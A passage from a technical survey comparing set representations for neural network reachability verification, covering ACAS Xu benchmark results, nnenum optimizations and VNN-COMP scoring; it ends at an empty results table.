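The program still has to round down when it calculates the bound. Neumaier and Shcherbina do this with directed rounding and interval arithmetic, and say the extra steps take little computation. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, says the calculation takes on the order of n² operations for n variables with finite limits. In exact analysis, the input box provides those limits. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes another method, which adjusts the multipliers until they satisfy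 the dual constraints exactly. This is faster than solving a sequence of LPs in exact arithmetic.

These checks only cover the LP as the program built it. The program has already rounded V and C while multiplying by the weight matrices, and the deployed network also rounds its own calculations. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims and constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

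Accounting for this rounding takes extra work even without LPs. GPUPoly, the verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), stores an interval for each coefficient and rounds its ends outwards. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. Checking the network's actual code is harder still. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its best configuration, ESBMC returned 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. In one configuration, CBMC returned 371 correct answers and 121 incorrect ones.

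### Question by question

In this table, n is the number of neurons in the layer and m the number of predicate variables.

| Question | Halfspace polytope | Zonotope | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are one neuron's bounds? | Two LPs in n variables | Centre plus or minus one sum | Two LPs in m variables |
| Is the set empty? | One LP in n variables | Never | One LP in m variables |
| Does it touch an unsafe half-space? | One LP | One sum | One LP |
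| Does it touch an unsafe polytope? | One LP | One LP, with a variable per generator | One LP |
| Does it contain a given point? | Substitute the point | One LP | One LP |
| Does it lie inside a given halfspace polytope? | One LP per outer inequality | One sum per outer inequality | One LP per outer inequality |
| Does it contain another set of its own kind? | One LP per outer inequality | Hard in general | Hard in general, one LP if the outer V has independent columns and the inner constraints are full-dimensional |
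| What are the k corners of a drawing in the plane? | About 2k LPs | Sort the generators | About 2k LPs |

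## Experiments that run different set representations on the same networks

Researchers have compared set representations mostly on the ACAS Xu networks. These networks are small enough for exact methods to finish, so researchers can measure how much precision an over-approximation loses and how much time it saves.

### The ACAS Xu properties

Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance, the angle at which it appears, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the advice with the lowest score. The advice also depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These two variables take only a few fixed values, so engineers trained a separate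 network for each of the 45 combinations. The networks have names such as N2_8.

Guy Katz and colleagues listed ten safety properties for these networks in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex. Reluplex is an exact verifier that uses a logic solver to search for an input that violates a property, rather than computing a reachable set.

Property 3 covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, for which the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Property 1 covers a slow intruder at least 55,947 feet away, for which the "clear of conflict" score must not exceed 1,500. Property 1 is a harder test for exact methods because both angles can take any value, which makes its input set much larger.

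### Seventeen checks with polytopes, zonotopes and stars

In 2019, Tran and colleagues tested all three representations on 17 network-property pairs, all of them safe. They ran the exact polytope and star programs on 90 cores of an Amazon cloud machine, and each over-approximation on a single core. The polytope program had a time limit of one hour for each check, and Reluplex had 24 hours.

The over-approximate methods were DeepZ, which uses zonotopes; DeepPoly; and a single star. DeepPoly encloses the ReLU graph in a triangle with a single line as its lower bound. The star uses the smallest possible triangle, which has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram.

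| Method | Cores | Proved safe, out of 17 | Seconds per finished check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 90 | 17 | 6.3 to 1,481 |
| Exact polytopes | 90 | 10 | 233 to 2,759 |
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Zonotope | 1 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Single star | 1 | 14 | 5.5 to 13.8 |

The polytope program ran out of time on the other seven checks. The over-approximations always finished, but their output sets often touched the unsafe region, which left the answer unknown.

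Tran and colleagues report that exact stars were more than 70 times faster than polytopes, averaged over 16 ratios. Six of these ratios are lower bounds, because the polytope run timed out and they divided the one-hour limit by the star program's time. They left out a seventh timeout, on network N1_1 with property 1, where the star program took 1,481 seconds and so is only known to be at least 2.4 times faster.

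On the ten checks that both programs finished, stars were between 36 and 80 times faster, with an average of 50. The total times were 11,594 seconds for polytopes and 226 for stars, a ratio of about 51. Counting the seven timeouts at their lower bounds gives an average speedup of at least 65 times over all 17 checks.

The comparison is well controlled in some ways, since both programs belong to the NNV toolbox, process a network layer by layer and had the same number of cores. But the same group wrote both programs and was proposing stars as the improvement. The polytope program also relies on the set library of the MATLAB package MPT, so its times depend partly on how well that library handles flat polytopes in 50 dimensions.

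Also, only the polytope program runs a containment test after each split. The measured factor includes the time this test takes, although a polytope program doesn't need it.

An earlier paper by Tran and colleagues, also from 2019, breaks down the polytope program's running time. The program took 4,638 seconds to verify property 3 on network N2_4 on a four-core desktop computer. Testing the 345 final polytopes against the unsafe region took only about two of those seconds. The last two layers usually accounted for more than half of the computation, because by then there are many polytopes and each has many inequalities. This fits the algebra, since affine maps and projections are the difficult steps for polytopes.

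### What the zonotope's speed costs

The zonotope program took about 1.2 seconds for all 17 checks, and the single star took 109 seconds. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to how neuron bounds are computed. A zonotope program computes them with a sum, while their star program solves linear programs that grow from layer to layer.

The star took longer but proved nine more properties, and its three failures were all on property 2. DeepPoly took about as long as the star and proved only one more property than the zonotope. Tran and colleagues had rewritten both DeepPoly and DeepZ inside NNV so that they could draw the output sets, so the times are for their versions, not the original tools.

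The results also suggest trying the zonotope first, then the single star on the 12 remaining checks, and exact stars on the last three. The published times for this sequence add up to about 203 seconds, compared with 1,970 seconds for exact stars on every check. Most of the saving comes from N1_1 with property 1, which took exact stars 1,481 seconds on 90 cores and the zonotope 0.07 seconds on one core.

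All 17 properties hold, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare on unsafe networks. An over-approximation can't confirm a violation, and the exact star program computed the whole reachable set before checking for one.

### How much of the speed came from 90 cores

Tran and colleagues also report that exact stars were on average 19 times faster than Reluplex. Reluplex can use only one core, so they repeated the check of property 3 on network N2_8 with different numbers of cores.

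| Program | Cores | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 653 |
| Exact stars | 1 | 790 |
| Exact stars | 10 | 80 |
| Exact stars | 90 | 31 |

On a single core, the star program was slower than Reluplex. Ten cores made it almost ten times faster, because the cores can process the stars in a layer independently. Going from 10 to 90 cores made it only another 2.6 times faster.

The advantage over Reluplex on this check therefore came entirely from parallel computing. That can't explain the advantage over polytopes, since both programs had 90 cores, although they may not have used them equally well.

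In a demonstration on the same network, 60 of 421 stars reached the unsafe region of a made-up property. Tran and colleagues used those 60 stars to construct the complete set of inputs responsible in 0.99 seconds. They point out that random simulation can easily find a single bad input, so the benefit is having all of them. Because they reused the reachable set, they also didn't have to analyse the network again for the new property.

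### Image classifiers

In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues trained five networks to recognize handwritten digits. They took one image of the digit 1 and allowed each of its 784 pixel values to change by up to δ. For each method, they searched to within 0.0001 for the largest δ at which the method could still prove that the network gives the same answer.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Single star | Exact stars |
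|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | At least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | Timeout |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | Timeout |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | Timeout |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | Timeout |

The star's largest gain over the zonotope was 24%, on the network with two hidden layers. On the networks with one hidden layer, the three over-approximations gave the same result.

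Part of the reason is that errors can't build up across layers when there is only one hidden layer. The input set is a box, so every method computes exact neuron bounds for the first hidden layer. In a deeper network, a looser set after one layer gives wider bounds in the next, which makes the relaxations there looser too. But one hidden layer doesn't guarantee a tie, since the triangle is still smaller than the parallelogram. Most neurons may have kept the same sign under such small changes and needed no relaxation.

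Exact stars finished within the one-hour limit on only one network. Their result there was 0.0058, which means the single star underestimated the safe range by at least 17%. The experiment used only one image per network, so it is a demonstration and does not estimate how the methods compare on images in general.

The star paper excludes polytopes and Reluplex from this experiment because neither can handle such a high-dimensional input set. The number of inputs that vary matters here, not the total number of inputs. In their polytope paper, Tran and colleagues let only seven pixels of a digit change, by up to 0.7 each. Using one core, the exact polytope program then finished in 244 seconds on a network with 141 neurons and 685 seconds on one with 250. It timed out on a network with 1,000 neurons.

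### Polytopes that keep their corners and faces

The slow polytope implementation in the 2019 experiment stores inequalities and computes everything else when needed. An implementation can also store each polytope's vertices and faces and update them as it goes, which can be faster than solving linear programs when only a few inputs vary.

Knowing the corners makes neuron bounds easy, because a linear function on a polytope always takes its largest and smallest values at corners. Take the third neuron from the earlier example, x_3 = 3 + 3α_1 + α_2, on the square where both variables lie between -1 and 1. Its values at the four corners are:

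| Corner | x_3 |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 |
| (1, -1) | 5 |
| (-1, 1) | 1 |
| (-1, -1) | -1 |

The bounds are therefore -1 and 7, and the program finds them without solving a linear program. For a five-dimensional box, which has 32 corners, bounding one neuron takes 160 multiplications.

The split at x_3 = 0 uses the square's edges. Among the corners, x_3 is negative only at (-1, -1), so the cut crosses the two edges that meet there, at (-1, 0) and (-2/3, -1). The negative piece is the triangle formed by (-1, -1) and the two crossing points. The positive piece is a pentagon formed by the square's other three corners and the same two crossing points.

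In higher dimensions, the program must also determine which new corners are joined by an edge before it can make the next cut. It can get this from the face lattice, which records which faces of the polytope contain which others. Yang and colleagues describe intersecting polytopes with the neurons' hyperplanes as one of the main challenges for polytope methods, and they use the lattice to solve it.

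They published the method in March 2020. It computes exact reachable sets, and a program can run it in parallel.

*Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, May 2021) replaces the lattice with a smaller table that has one row for each facet and one column for each corner. An entry is 1 if the corner lies on the facet and 0 if it doesn't. Two corners are joined by an edge exactly when no third corner lies on all the facets they share, so the edges can be recovered from the table. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) also uses this table and, citing the earlier paper, describes the method as very efficient compared with other set representations.

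Both records grow exponentially with the number of inputs that vary. For a box, the sizes are:

| Varying inputs | Corners | Entries in the facet-corner table | Faces in the lattice | Inequalities in a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 27 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | 243 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 59,049 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 41,943,040 | About 3.5 billion | 40 |

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so both representations start small. With 20 inputs, a star still starts with only 40 inequalities, while the face lattice has billions of faces. Results on ACAS Xu therefore don't carry over to image classifiers in which every pixel varies.

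### A program that stores only corners

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, store the corners and recompute the edges at every layer. To test whether an edge joins two corners, their program takes their midpoint. If it can write the midpoint as a weighted average of corners that leaves out at least one of the two, there is no edge. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so the program tests 496 pairs.

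They tested property 1 on all 45 networks, with a 24-hour limit for each. Their exact program verified 43 networks, while ExactReach, the halfspace method of Xiang and colleagues, verified none. Two over-approximate methods, including the zonotope method by Gehr and colleagues that preceded DeepZ, finished on all 45 networks but reported a violation every time. The comparison didn't include stars.

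A vertex description is a poor choice for over-approximation because merging sets can greatly increase the number of corners. After three layers of one network, the exact program had 149 sets with 2,502 corners in total, or about 17 per set. When another version of the program merged all the pieces of each layer into a single convex set, that set had 313,286 corners. This approximate version took longer than the exact one, whereas with stars the approximate version was faster.

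However, the proof that the program is exact has a problem. The program cuts a polytope along all the planes x_i = 0 at once. According to the proof, the corners of each piece are the old corners, the points where an old edge crosses one of the planes, and possibly the origin. This is true in two dimensions but not always in three.

In the box with x_1 and x_2 between -1 and 1 and x_3 between 1 and 2, the piece with x_1 ≥ 0 and x_2 ≥ 0 has a corner at (0, 0, 1). This point is in the middle of the box's bottom face, so it is neither on an edge of the box nor at the origin. A program that follows the proof would miss this corner and lose part of the set.

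Cutting one neuron at a time avoids the error. The cut at x_1 = 0 creates a new edge across the bottom face, from (0, -1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), and the next cut crosses that edge at (0, 0, 1).

The 43 verdicts may still be correct, since Reluplex's published results for property 1 contain 41 proofs and no violations. But a set with missing outputs can't prove that a network is safe, so these runs are weak evidence for the method, and the corner counts for the exact program may be too low.

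### An outside test of the face-lattice program

In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022), from a different group, ran the face-lattice code to compare it with their own program. RPM stores inequalities on the network's inputs together with an affine map to the outputs, which amounts to a star set. It starts in one region of the input space, solves linear programs to find the region's boundaries, and crosses them into neighbouring regions until it has covered the whole input set.

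The experiments tested property 3 on four networks. Every program ran on one core of a 2013 laptop, and the times are in seconds. Marabou is another exact verifier.

| Network | Property 3 | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1_7 | Violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N1_8 | Violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N3_8 | Holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
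| N5_6 | Holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

On the two safe networks, the face-lattice program was about twice as fast as RPM. Both programs had to cover the whole input set on these networks, so these results come closest to comparing corners with linear programs on star-like sets. They suggest that corners are modestly faster at five inputs. Vincent and Schwager themselves call the face lattice the fastest existing exact reachability method, although their table doesn't include NNV's stars.

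On the two unsafe networks, RPM was more than 500 times faster, mainly because it can stop at the first unsafe region it finds, while the face-lattice program finishes the whole computation before it reports a result. This difference has little to do with the representation, since a star program can also stop early if it follows one path to the output before starting the next.

### Between zonotopes and stars

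Storing corners avoids linear programs by keeping more information about each set. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (2024), instead restrict the constraints so that a faster method can replace the general LP solver. Like a star, a hexatope or octatope is an affine image {c + Vα}, but its constraints on α must have a particular form.

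| Representation | Constraints allowed on α |
|---|---|
| Zonotope | Limits on single variables |
| Hexatope | Also limits on differences, α_i - α_j ≤ d |
| Octatope | Also limits on sums, such as α_i + α_j ≤ d |
| Star set | Any linear inequality |

With two variables, limits on each variable give a rectangle. Limits on their difference can add two sides to make a hexagon, and limits on their sum can add two more to make an octagon.

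The restriction helps because it turns the linear program into a network flow problem. Suppose the program maximizes w·α subject to constraints of the form α_i - α_j ≤ d_ij. As with any LP, the maximum equals the smallest upper bound obtained by multiplying the constraints by non-negative numbers so that their left sides add up to w·α. Here, each variable corresponds to a junction and each constraint to a pipe from junction i to junction j. The multipliers are the flows through the pipes, and w_i is the amount that enters at junction i. The bound to minimize is the sum of each pipe's flow times its d_ij. An extra junction with the fixed value 0 represents limits on single variables.

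For example, to maximize 3α_1 + α_2 on the square, three units enter at the first junction and one unit enters at the second. All four flow to the extra junction at a cost of 1 each. The total cost is 4, which equals the maximum, reached at the corner (1, 1).

This is the minimum-cost flow problem, which has algorithms whose number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on the size of the coefficients. No such algorithm is known for general linear programs.

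However, an octatope can't represent most ReLU splits exactly. It allows the cut α_1 + α_2 ≥ 0 from the diamond example, but not the cut 3α_1 + α_2 ≤ -3 from the third neuron, because the coefficients in that cut differ in size. When a cut isn't allowed, the program has to enclose the piece in a larger set.

The triangle that this cut leaves has corners (-1, -1), (-1, 0) and (-2/3, -1) and area 1/6. Its smallest enclosing axis-aligned rectangle has area 1/3. Limits on the difference α_1 - α_2 remove nothing from the rectangle, but the limit α_1 + α_2 ≤ -1 on the sum cuts off one corner and reduces the area to 5/18. In this example, the octatope therefore removes a third of the rectangle's area outside the triangle, and the hexatope removes none.

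Bak, Dohmen and colleagues report that the basic operations are faster for hexatopes and octatopes than for stars. They also tried output range computations on several ACAS Xu benchmarks and concluded that the two forms "show promise as a practical abstract domain". Their results don't establish whether the faster optimization makes up for the looser cuts when a verifier has to prove a property.

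### The same method in two programs

These experiments all compare complete programs, so their results can depend heavily on the implementation as well as the set representation. The original Reluplex program produced 41 proofs of property 1 in its published results. Zago and colleagues ran the same method in a version written in the Julia programming language, with 24 hours for each network, and it finished none of the 45.

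ExactReach came from the same Julia library, so its failure on all 45 networks may be due as much to the library as to halfspace polytopes. Zago and colleagues had also written their own program to use many cores.

The choice of LP solver also affects the measured times. RPM uses GLPK, an open-source solver, and much of its work is solving linear programs. A faster solver would shorten the running times of RPM and any star-set program, but would do little to speed up a program that computes neuron bounds from the vertices. A different solver could therefore reduce or eliminate the factor-of-two difference between RPM and the face lattice program.

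The gap between stars and the 2019 polytope program is harder to attribute to causes other than the set representation, because both ran in the same toolbox on the same number of cores, and we would expect a large difference from the algebra. But the set library and the containment test also changed, so the factor of 50 measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two programs.

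## Tests that change one part of a star-based verifier

Bak and colleagues changed their own program, nnenum, one step at a time and timed it after each change. All versions use star sets and the enumeration algorithm, so they explore the same paths on a safe network. Most changes affect only how often nnenum solves a linear program (LP) to find the possible signs of a neuron.

The test covers ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Of these 180 instances, 135 are safe and 45 contain a violation. Each version ran on a six-core laptop with a ten-minute limit per instance.

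| Version of nnenum | Solved, out of 180 | Total seconds on property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, testing copies of each star | 90 | 3,500 |
| Depth-first search instead | 124 | 3,370 |
| Neuron bounds instead of copies | 131 | 1,640 |
| Sample point added | 147 | 810 |
| Zonotope added | 147 | 430 |
| Bounds for the whole layer at once | 152 | 330 |
| Zonotope's box shrunk after each cut, without LPs | 166 | 310 |
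| 12 threads | 180 | 90 |

These counts and rounded totals come from the running times that Bak and colleagues list for each instance. Their text gives approximate counts of 90 for breadth-first search, 120 for depth-first search and 145 with the zonotope and sample point, which match their graphs. The last column uses property 3 because every version finished all 45 of its instances.

### Search order and bounds

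Breadth-first search finishes each layer before it starts the next, while depth-first search follows one path to the output first. Both can reach the same sets, so they give the same answer. But a depth-first program can stop early if it finds a violation, and all 34 additional instances it solved contain one. On safe instances, the order made little difference. For example, property 3 on network N1_2 took 534 seconds breadth-first and 533 seconds depth-first.

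The first versions found a neuron's possible signs by cutting the star at x_i = 0 and testing whether each part was empty. The next version computed the minimum and maximum of x_i on the original star. This gives the same signs, because the star has a point with x_i ≤ 0 exactly when the minimum is at most zero, and similarly for the maximum.

Both methods solve two LPs per neuron, but computing the bounds avoids the copying and extra constraints, and it halved the total time on property 3.

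### A sample point that replaces one LP

The next version stores one concrete point with each star. The point can start anywhere in the input set, such as the centre of the input box, and the program applies every affine map to both the point and the star.

If x_i is positive at the point, the program only has to compute the minimum to check whether x_i can also be negative. If x_i is negative at the point, it only has to compute the maximum. It needs to solve two LPs only when x_i is exactly zero at the point.

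For example, the neuron from earlier is x_3 = 3 + 3α_1 + α_2, on the square where α_1 and α_2 lie between -1 and 1. At the centre of the square, x_3 is 3, so the program only computes the minimum. The minimum is -1, at the corner (-1, -1), so the star has to split. The positive piece keeps the centre as its sample point and the negative piece uses the corner that the LP found, so no additional work is needed to find a valid sample point for either piece.

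Suppose the program next checks x_1 = α_1 + α_2 on the negative piece. At the new sample point, x_1 = -2, so the program only needs to compute the maximum of x_1. That maximum is -1, so x_1 is always negative there and the piece doesn't split.

The sample point again halved the time on property 3, as we would expect from solving about half as many LPs. It also increased the number of solved instances from 131 to 147.

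### A zonotope that ignores the cuts

Even with the sample point, the program needs at least one LP per neuron. To avoid that last LP, Bak and colleagues added a zonotope to each star. The zonotope starts as the input box and goes through the same affine maps as the star, including the ones that set a coordinate to zero. When the star splits, the program adds the new constraint to the star but doesn't change the zonotope.

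A zonotope can't represent most cuts exactly, but this one only needs to contain the star. It does at the start, affine maps preserve containment, and a cut only makes the star smaller. Its bounds on each neuron are therefore always valid for the star, and computing them takes only a sum. If the bounds show that x_i has a single sign, the program needs no LP. Otherwise it solves an LP on the star as before, so the analysis remains exact.

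For example, the neuron input 3 + α_1 + α_2 lies between 1 and 5 on the whole square. It is positive on every piece of the square, however many splits came before, so the neuron never needs an LP.

This zonotope also avoids DeepZ's parallelograms, because nnenum follows one sign pattern at a time and never has to relax a neuron. The zonotope's only error comes from the missing cuts.

On property 3, the zonotope reduced the total time from 810 to 430 seconds. But it had almost no effect on property 1, which has a much larger input set. With or without the zonotope, the verifier finished the same 14 instances in about 5,740 seconds. On a large input box, most neurons can take either sign, even if their sign is fixed on a small piece of the box. The zonotope still covers the whole box, so its bounds rarely show that a neuron's sign is fixed.

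### Bounds for the whole layer

Until this point, the program computed a neuron's possible signs only when it reached that neuron. The next version computes them for every neuron in a layer as soon as the star enters that layer. After a split, it recomputes them only for the remaining neurons that could still have either sign.

This is correct because each piece is a subset of the star it came from, so a neuron that is always positive on that star is also always positive on both pieces. If ten splits happen before the program reaches that neuron, one early computation can replace up to 1,024 later ones.

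The disadvantage is that the program may waste work computing bounds on an undecided neuron, since it has to compute them again after the next split. Overall, with the change, the program took about a quarter less time on property 3 and solved five more instances, all of property 1.

### Shrinking the box

The zonotope becomes less useful as the star gets smaller, so Bak and colleagues also tried shrinking the zonotope after each cut. They narrowed the interval for each predicate variable, so the result is still a zonotope.

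To see how this works, take the piece with x_3 ≤ 0. Its constraint on the predicate variables is

3α_1 + α_2 ≤ -3

The left side is smallest at the corner (-1, -1), where it equals -4. From there it can increase by at most 1, so α_1 can increase by at most 1/3, to -2/3, and α_2 by at most 1, to 0. The smaller box has α_1 between -1 and -2/3 and α_2 between -1 and 0.

On this box, x_1 = α_1 + α_2 lies between -2 and -2/3, so it is always negative. On the original box, the range is -2 to 2, so the program would have needed an LP. The smaller box contains every point that satisfies the constraint, so the zonotope still contains the star.

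The method is quick because it uses only the newest constraint and the current box, but it misses anything that follows only from several constraints together. For example, α_1 + α_2 ≤ 0 and α_2 - α_1 ≤ 0 each allow the full range of both variables, but adding them gives 2α_2 ≤ 0, which rules out half the range of α_2.

Bak and colleagues therefore also tried an exact version, which finds the smallest box by minimizing and maximizing each predicate variable with an LP. With five inputs, this takes ten LPs for each new piece.

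| Method | Solved, out of 180 | Property 3, all 45 instances | Property 1, 19 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinking | 152 | 330 s | 6,690 s |
| Smallest box, using LPs | 157 | 470 s | 4,300 s |
| Newest constraint only, no LPs | 166 | 310 s | 2,890 s |

The last column covers the 19 instances of property 1 that all three versions finished. On these instances, even the version with extra LPs saved time, because building a tighter zonotope took fewer LPs than it avoided. On property 3, the extra LPs made the program slower. The version without LPs had the lowest total on both properties, although its boxes can be larger.

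The zonotope helped on the hard instances only when it shrank along with the star. Adding it to the program that had a sample point solved no additional instances, while shrinking the zonotope's box without LPs solved 14 more.

### Twelve threads

The last 14 instances, all from property 1, needed parallel computing. Each thread keeps its own list of stars and gives some of them to any thread that has run out of work. With 12 threads on six cores, the longest safe instances took roughly a fifth of the time.

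On unsafe instances, the threads also change which paths the program explores first. The time for property 2 fell from 94 seconds to 2 on network N2_9 but rose from 2 seconds to 5 on N3_6. These differences depend partly on luck, so they shouldn't count as a general speedup.

The method kept getting faster with more cores on a larger machine. Property 2 on network N4_2 has 484,555 paths. Checking them took 655 seconds with one thread on the laptop and about 15 seconds on an Amazon server with 48 physical cores.

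### The same paths, 143 times faster

The effect of all these changes is clearest on property 9, where nnenum and the older NNV both explored 338,600 paths. nnenum took 88 seconds, while NNV took 12,576 seconds (about three and a half hours), or 143 times as long. Bak and colleagues round this ratio to about 150.

Property 9 has the largest gap among the five instances of properties 5 to 10 that both programs finished. Property 6 covers two separate input boxes, so it counts as two instances.

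| Property | Network | nnenum, seconds | NNV, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | N1_1 | 13 | 671 | 52 |
| 6, first box | N1_1 | 67 | 6,230 | 93 |
| 6, second box | N1_1 | 76 | 7,612 | 100 |
| 9 | N3_3 | 88 | 12,576 | 143 |
| 10 | N4_5 | 12 | 457 | 38 |

On the easier property 3, the published times add up to about 1,740 seconds for NNV and 90 for nnenum, a ratio of 19. Starting Python 45 times took about 27 of nnenum's 90 seconds.

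These ratios reflect more than the time saved by solving fewer LPs. nnenum ran with 12 threads, which could account for a factor of about five if NNV used only one core. NNV also runs in MATLAB, while nnenum does not. But the difference in language can't explain the whole gap, because nnenum's first version took twice as long as NNV on property 3.

Memory handling may explain part of it. Tran and colleagues' 2020 paper on NNV lists times and path counts for property 3, using four cores. NNV took 3.3 milliseconds per path on a network with 16,179 paths and 5.6 milliseconds on one with 70,631. In Bak and colleagues' test on property 9, it took 37 milliseconds per path. The setups differ, but a program that keeps every star in a layer in memory at once could produce this pattern.

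In the 2019 comparison by Tran and colleagues, exact stars were 36 to 80 times faster than polytopes on the checks that both programs finished, but two programs that both use stars can differ in speed by more than that. A speed ratio between two tools is therefore weak evidence about their set representations, unless the rest of the code is equally well optimized.

The optimizations also change how exact analysis compares with other approaches. On property 9, two verifiers that combine over-approximation with refinement, ERAN and Neurify, took 318 and 393 seconds. Judging by NNV alone, we would conclude that enumerating paths is much slower than refinement, but nnenum was faster than both. (ERAN used a preset division of the input space into 6,300 regions, and its time doesn't include the work of finding that number.)

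Over-approximation with a single star had little advantage either. NNV's version proved 68 of the 180 instances, and nnenum's exact analysis also finished all of those quickly. The largest difference was on property 3 with network N3_3, where the single star took 1.2 seconds and exact analysis took 3.1 seconds. With a faster exact program, trying over-approximation first saves very little time on these networks, although it had seemed a useful way to avoid long exact runs based on the 2019 times.

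### NNV's own shortcut

According to Tran and colleagues, NNV can also avoid LPs by first estimating each neuron's range from the ranges of the predicate variables alone. The same calculation gives the neuron bounds of a zonotope that ignores the cuts, although NNV never constructs a separate zonotope.

Bak and colleagues measured how much time this calculation saves by comparing a version that always solved two LPs per neuron with one that tried the zonotope first, both without the sample point. Trying the zonotope first reduced the total time on property 3 from 1,640 to 670 seconds, a factor of 2.4. Both versions solved 131 instances in total. On property 1 with network N1_1, the saving was only 10%, from 399 to 359 seconds.

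The estimate matters more for image networks, which can have millions of neurons. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) arrange a star's centre and generators as images so that their program can apply convolutions to them directly. Their example layer has 224 × 224 × 32 values, or about 1.6 million. If each LP took 0.01 seconds, finding both bounds for every value would take about nine hours. Their program therefore estimates the ranges first and solves LPs only for the values that might change sign.

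They use the same shortcut for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of an image. Suppose the four values in a block are 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between -2 and 2, so the first value ranges from 2 to 6. Since 3 is always larger than 2 and 0, the program can discard those two values without an LP. Only 4 + α and 3 remain, and the star splits at α = -1.

Solving LPs still took most of the running time after this filtering. On VGG19, a large image classifier, the program handled the convolutional and fully connected layers quickly and spent most of its time on the 18 ReLU layers and five max-pooling layers. Tran and colleagues conclude that further speedups would require solving fewer LPs.

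In 2021, NNV's developers also added an outer zonotope to each star, so that NNV could use it in the same way to rule out splits before solving LPs.

### Limits of these tests

All the step-by-step measurements come from the ACAS Xu networks, which each have five inputs and 300 neurons. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overfitted their improvements to these networks, though they expect similar results on other small control networks.

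Shrinking the box is likely to help less with many inputs. The exact version takes two LPs per predicate variable, so a piece with 784 varying pixels would need 1,568 LPs instead of ten. In the version without LPs, a cut through the centre of the box shrinks a variable's interval only if that variable can change the left side of the constraint by more than all the others combined. This can easily happen with two variables but is much less likely with 784.

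None of these changes reduces the number of paths either. Property 7 allows the entire input space, and nnenum took 5,948 seconds to find a violation, compared with 804 for Neurify. On property 1 with network N1_1, Neurify took 0.1 seconds and nnenum took 10. The property allows outputs up to 1,500 and the network's output always stays below 1, so a very loose over-approximation is enough to prove it, while exact analysis still has to explore every path.

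Bak and colleagues also ran nnenum on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It succeeded when the allowed changes to the image were small enough, but they consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks and recommend over-approximation with refinement instead.

Each change was measured on top of the previous ones, so the order of the tests also affects the results. The zonotope might have looked more useful if its first version had included the shrinking box.

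Every version uses stars, so the tests don't measure how much the star representation contributes. Most of the improvements would also work with halfspace polytopes. A polytope program could keep a sample point for each set, compute bounds for a whole layer at once, and keep a zonotope that goes through the same affine maps but not the cuts. It would still have to compute the affine maps of the polytopes, which would remain the slow step. A fair comparison of the two representations would need a polytope program with the same improvements as nnenum.

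## What the verification competitions show

Most experiments so far come from groups testing their own tools. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, the organizers run all the tools on the same problems. Teams entered tools based on stars and zonotopes in both 2025 and 2026. Several organizers also enter tools, so the competition isn't fully independent, but its rules and results are public.

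### How the competition works

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines an instance as one network, one property and a time limit, and a benchmark as a group of related instances. Participants vote on the proposed benchmarks. Any benchmark that at least half of them choose goes into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track.

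The organizers run the tools on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Each team picks a server type, such as one with 64 virtual processors or one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor (GPU). In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used the GPU server.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a violation. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time or can't decide. Tools earned no points for speed in either year. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive scores in proportion to their points. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

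A tool that reports a violation has to supply an input, and the organizers run the network on it. A claim that the property holds comes without a proof, so the organizers can usually show it is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Overall results

The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible scores were 1,600 and 2,400. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the 2025 results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table gives each tool's place in brackets.

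| Tool | Main method | 2025 score | 2025 solved | 2026 score | 2026 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
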